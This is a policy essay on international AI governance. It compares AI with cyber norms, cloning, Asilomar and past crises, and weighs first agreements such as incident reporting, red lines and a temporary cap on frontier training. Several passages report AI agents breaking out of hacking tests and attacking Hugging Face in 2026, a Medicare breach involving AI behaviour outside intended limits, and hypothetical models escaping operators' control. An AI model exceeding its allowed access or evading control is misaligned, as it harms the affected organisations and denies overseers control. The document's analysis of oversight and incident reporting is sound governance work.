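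When a pledge requires little change, keeping it is weak evidence that a country would keep a more demanding one. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the promise required almost no change. China publishes much less about its nuclear forces, but there is no public evidence that it planned to let a computer decide. If both countries keep the promise for 20 years, they will have shown very little about whether they would keep a limit on training frontier AI. A promise to keep AI out of the systems that detect incoming missiles would be a harder test, because both armed forces have reasons to want it there.

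Even so, a promise that is easy to keep today can become harder to keep. If AI became so good at judging attacks that generals wanted to rely on it, the same promise would start to restrain them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) similarly argues that a treaty can attract countries that already mean to comply and still influence what they do afterwards.

### Cyberspace: agreed norms and continuing attacks

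In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting attackers operate from one's own territory. On 23 December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

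In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain blamed Russia for that too, but Russia denied responsibility. UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021, but the attacks continued. In July 2026, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), still listed hospitals and critical infrastructure among the targets.

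Cyber operations are useful to governments, and attackers can hide who they are or work through criminals. Victims can impose sanctions, but the norms themselves carry no penalty. Governments do cite the norms when they accuse one another, and there might have been more attacks without the norms, but their effect is hard to measure. The same is true of a separate promise in 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal business secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise.

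Talks on cyber security have lasted longer than any improvement in states' behaviour. In July 2025, after four years of work, UN members agreed to create a permanent body on the subject, according to Meyer's *Global Cyber Security* (2026). Meyer thinks technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the norms. The new body decides everything by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. One of its early meetings ended without agreement even on a provisional agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

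At the first full session, in July 2026, Russia called for legally binding agreements and improvements to the UN's directory of national contact points, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). With the directory, officials investigating an attack at least know whom to call. Two specialist groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

### Human cloning: restraint without a treaty

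In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Four years later, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States wanted to ban both, while Britain and others wanted to protect the research.

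Neither side gave way, so there was no treaty on human cloning. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain and China voted against it and continued to allow cloning research.

Nobody is known to have cloned a baby. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning can't explain much of this restraint, because many countries had already banned the practice. The technique was also unreliable and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a clinic trying to clone people would have had to accept many miscarriages and sick children. Demand was low because infertile couples had other treatments and a cloned baby had no military use.

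Restraint can fail when a technique becomes easy enough for one small team to use, as happened with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Asilomar: scientists who paused first

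In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere did so.

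About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. They agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded. Other countries wrote similar rules, and governments relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

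The pause was easier to keep because it was short and few laboratories could do the work. Most of them depended on public grants, and there was hardly any industry yet. Scientists also policed themselves to some extent because they wanted to publish their results. But the conference left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme at the time and later used genetic engineering in it, so the restraint didn't extend to the people most likely to misuse the technique.

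In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a similar letter about AI, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, far more than had signed Berg's letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Berg's group included many of the people who would have done the experiments, whereas most of those who signed the AI letter had no control over the companies' work. The companies were also competing for customers.

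### Which case is closest?

The table compares the three cases with AI.

| Feature | Cyber operations | Human cloning | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Many states and criminal groups | Specialist laboratories and clinics | A small number of academic laboratories | A few companies can build it, but many people can use copied models |
| Commercial value | High for criminals, and for states that steal secrets | Low | Low at first | Very high |
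| Military value | High | None | Possible, but not discussed at Asilomar | High |
| Visibility of breaches | Often low, because attackers hide | Medium, since a genetic test could confirm a clone | Low inside a laboratory, higher once scientists published | High for large data centres, low for military use |
| Speed of change | Fast | Slow | Fast | Very fast |

AI looks most like cyberspace, especially in its military value and in how easily governments can hide what they do with it. This similarity suggests that voluntary norms on military AI are unlikely to work well. The main difference is that training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, while a cyberattacker may need only a few computers.

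Asilomar is a better model for some narrower problems. Laboratories that test AI agents' hacking skills could agree to isolate more dangerous tests more strictly, much as the biologists did with bacteria. Companies would lose few customers by doing this, and it might have prevented the break-ins of 2026. The agreement would not prevent an army from building a similar agent on purpose.

Comparisons like these can mislead because people choose them to support an argument. Supporters of an AI treaty are more likely to mention the Montreal Protocol than the 1979 Moon Agreement, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Opponents can be just as selective in picking failures. The Hoffman review partly corrects for this, although researchers also prefer to study well-known treaties.

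The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons is a forgotten failure that may be more relevant to AI than most of the successful treaties. Governments meeting in The Hague agreed to it for five years. Balloons were hard to steer, so armies gave up very little. By the time governments met to renew the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes looked much more useful, and France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not sign.

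## Would a disaster or a small first agreement lead states to act?

A disaster might lead states to act together on AI, but past disasters suggest that any agreement would be narrow, and that it would come quickly only if someone had already drafted it. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments took five months to adopt a duty to warn one another of such accidents. Seven years after Covid-19 appeared, they still can't sign their pandemic treaty. Researchers have proposed small first agreements on AI, and states could adopt the most practical one, a duty to report serious incidents, without waiting for a disaster.

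### The case for expecting a crisis first

In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding agreements on frontier AI are close to impossible today and may become possible only after a crisis. They imagine financial markets freezing as AI systems fail one after another, autonomous weapons starting a conflict, or a model escaping its operators' control. In normal times, any powerful state or company with something to lose can delay or block a proposal. After a shock, leaders must decide within days, and blocking a joint response becomes much harder to defend. The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and opponents recover.

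Not every crisis leads states to act. According to the paper, that depends on whether leaders present the event as a shared threat, someone has the accepted authority to take charge, institutions exist to carry out decisions, and the main countries' interests stay aligned. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board in 2009 and agreed on stricter bank capital rules, known as Basel III, in 2010. Poorer countries also hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules.

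The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had much less effect. The program locked files, demanded a ransom, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. In June 2017, a UN expert group on cyber security failed to agree on a report.

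The paper therefore advises governments to prepare. They could draft agreements now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. The paper's example is an American-led draft on HFCs, which existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Governments could also give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and rehearse together. The paper also advises companies to build in ways to shut down a model or block its most dangerous outputs.

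The advice is sensible even if the thesis behind it is too strong. The paper examines three well-known crises in detail, so it can't show how often a crisis leads to no action. States have also acted without a crisis. No biological disaster preceded the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Montreal Protocol's negotiators relied mainly on a forecast, although the discovery of the ozone hole had alarmed the public.

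### Why Chernobyl produced a treaty faster than Covid-19

The table compares three shocks and the agreements that followed.

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | What it asked of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | 8 to 10 months | Keep a line open; test nuclear weapons only underground |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | Warn countries that radiation could reach; cooperate on emergency help |
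| Covid-19, declared an emergency in January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years, and not yet open for signature | Share pathogens and the resulting vaccines, on terms still in dispute |

During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The hotline, originally a teleprinter link, solved that problem without requiring either side to give up any weapons. The two governments later used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website.

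The test ban was a bigger concession, but it also avoided the hardest issue. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban since 1958 and disagreed about the inspections they would need to detect underground tests. In 1963 they left underground tests out of the ban. They could detect most other tests from a distance, so they didn't need inspectors.

The same crisis also fed the arms race. Soviet leaders backed down when they had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. By 1970, they had about three times as many warheads as in 1962.

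After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. They could move quickly partly because the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The duty to warn also didn't require anyone to rebuild a reactor, and it doesn't cover nuclear weapons accidents, which countries may choose to report. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

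After Covid-19, negotiators faced a harder problem, which was largely who should get vaccines and on what terms. Countries already had to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing them, under rules they had revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. After three years of negotiation, a committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full World Health Assembly adopted it the next day.

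But governments had postponed an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, and in May 2026 they extended the talks by up to a year, as WHO (2026) explains. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

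Developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen. Richer countries' reluctance is one of the main reasons for the delay, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Nearly all the regional groups raised the issue of contracts at the September talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Another round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex, and negotiators plan three more between January and March (Boursorama, 2026, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

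The size of a disaster doesn't determine how fast governments act. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, while Chernobyl killed about 30 in the first few months, though many more may have died of cancer later. The faster agreements imposed only light duties, and negotiators had been working on several of them before the disasters. The pandemic talks have to settle a conflict between rich and poor countries, while governments also disagree about the virus's origin and the United States has left the WHO. Talks on an AI agreement would probably be slow for similar reasons if they had to settle who gets access to advanced models.

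### How an AI crisis could backfire

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to lead to cooperation if it hurts all the major powers and its cause is clear. If an AI agent cut off electricity in a Chinese city and investigators traced it to an American model, the US government might say that criminals had stolen a copy, while the Chinese government suspected an attack. That crisis would hurt only one major power, and its cause would be unclear. In July 2026, the public didn't learn whose agent had attacked Hugging Face until five days after the company announced the break-in, and a delay that long would be dangerous between rival armed forces.

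A frightening event can also make a technology look more valuable. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States created NASA and a new military research agency within a year. If an AI system proved capable of shutting down a national power grid, some generals would want to acquire it, while others would want stricter controls.

The incidents of 2026 changed some policies. Australia began considering mandatory reporting after the Medicare breach, and the European Union now bans AI tools that digitally undress people. The United States and China agreed in principle on an incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

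The attack probably helped, but *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had proposed a hotline two years earlier. In May 2026, before either break-in, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The break-ins did little known damage, so they put much less pressure on governments than the crises that Chatham House studied.

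### Five possible first agreements

The table shows how five proposals might have worked in the incidents of 2026.

| First step | Level of cooperation | Obstacle it avoids | Likely effect in a known incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with a definition and a deadline | Incident notification | Needs no inspectors and limits nobody's AI | Australia hears about the Medicare breach 26 days sooner |
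| Exchange of testing methods | Shared facts, or common standards if states promise to test | Reveals no models or military secrets | Might expose the weak isolation in the Hugging Face test |
| A few prohibited uses ("red lines") | Mutual limits | Gives up only uses that few governments defend | Gives regulators a common rule against Grok's images |
| Response teams among allies | Incident notification, with some common standards | Needs no consensus and no deal with China | Brings in Australia's AI Safety Institute sooner |
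| Temporary limits on frontier AI | Mutual limits, verified if states allow it | Eases the fear of being stuck with a bad rule | Probably none, unless the limit predates the models |

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian research institute, has proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks. GCSP, which describes the proposal, suggests that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, the period in New York's new AI law. It says these could include stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, and AI behaviour outside intended limits.

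The last of these would cover the Medicare breach even though no one was hurt. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour deadline would have required a warning by 15 August. The actual warning came on 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, so companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents.

Past crises give good reason to doubt that rivals would use a communication channel when it mattered. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which supports a dedicated line, reports that China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate military phone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular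 meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. Officials who already know one another may be more willing to answer a call, although China did not answer in 2001 despite that agreement.

The United States and China could compare how they test AI for dangers without revealing what they find. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further by proposing that both countries promise to test any AI that helps with nuclear, military or crisis decisions before they use it. The tests would look for faults such as a tendency to recommend escalation. Neither country would have to share model weights, code or classified data.

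That secrecy makes the promise easier to accept but also weaker. A government could run the test, get an alarming result and use the system anyway without its rival knowing. Some testing methods are also risky to share, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may teach people how to get that help.

In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines for AI, covering areas such as child safety and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Wilkinson and colleagues propose attaching an agreed response to each line, such as issuing threat reports after a breach.

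In the Grok case, xAI blocked the sexualised deepfakes only where they were illegal. If every country had kept a promise to ban them, xAI would have had nowhere left to offer the feature. But agreeing on a ban is easier than enforcing it, as French prosecutors found when the United States reportedly refused to help them. Governments would also find it easiest to ban things they never wanted to do, so a ban would be little evidence of whether they could accept harder limits.

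**Allied response teams.** Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that allied safety institutes form joint teams of experts to respond to incidents, building on groups such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence network. In the Medicare case, Australia's institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A joint team could have involved the Australian institute at once and used the American institute's contacts to get information from OpenAI.

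These governments could start without anyone else's permission, and they already test models together. The main drawback is that the teams would deal with misunderstandings between allies, which are unlikely to start a war. They wouldn't help much if an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, and the Chinese government might see them as another bloc that excludes China.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how governments could end a temporary cap on the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed it. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined specified a goal that would end the treaty once it was met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

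Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. The ozone talks began with research, but he would start with the limit because AI develops so much faster.

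He also considered simpler conditions for ending the limit. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by its judgment.

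Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But a short notice period would also give a government a reason to prepare in secret if it suspected its rival of planning to leave.

The cap would also loosen as algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would mean another negotiation.

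### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of small steps say that states get used to cooperating and then attempt more. GCSP argues that the rules on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures. The ozone treaties fit this pattern well, since governments agreed on research in 1985 and cuts in 1987. The US-Soviet hotline came shortly before the test ban, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But governments that were already becoming more willing to cooperate would have produced the same sequence even if the early agreements had built no trust.

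Critics worry that a small agreement can satisfy the public and take the place of a stronger one. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is good evidence for this. Radioactive fallout had frightened people, and once most tests moved underground, there was less pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A comprehensive ban didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

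However, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections in 1963, so a complete test ban probably wasn't possible. The partial ban at least greatly reduced fallout. Washington and Beijing are similarly far from agreeing on a limit to frontier AI training, so a duty to report incidents would be unlikely to displace one.

The critics' worry is more serious in domestic politics, where governments could pass binding laws now. An American company that has signed the voluntary White House accord can tell Congress that legislation is unnecessary. Small international efforts can also stop, as the work on thresholds did after the Seoul summit.

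A first agreement is more likely to lead to further action if it sets a date for the next decision and produces evidence that negotiators will need. Incident reports could provide that evidence. After a year of them, governments would know much more about how often agents escape from tests and how much damage they do, which would help them decide where to set a threshold. They would learn much less from exchanging general views on AI's risks.

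Small steps can also prepare states for a crisis. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 gave negotiators something to work from when governments suddenly wanted a treaty after Chernobyl, although the guidelines had not stopped the Soviet Union from keeping quiet about the accident. American and Chinese officials could likewise define an AI incident and draft a duty to report one now, even if neither government is ready to sign an agreement.
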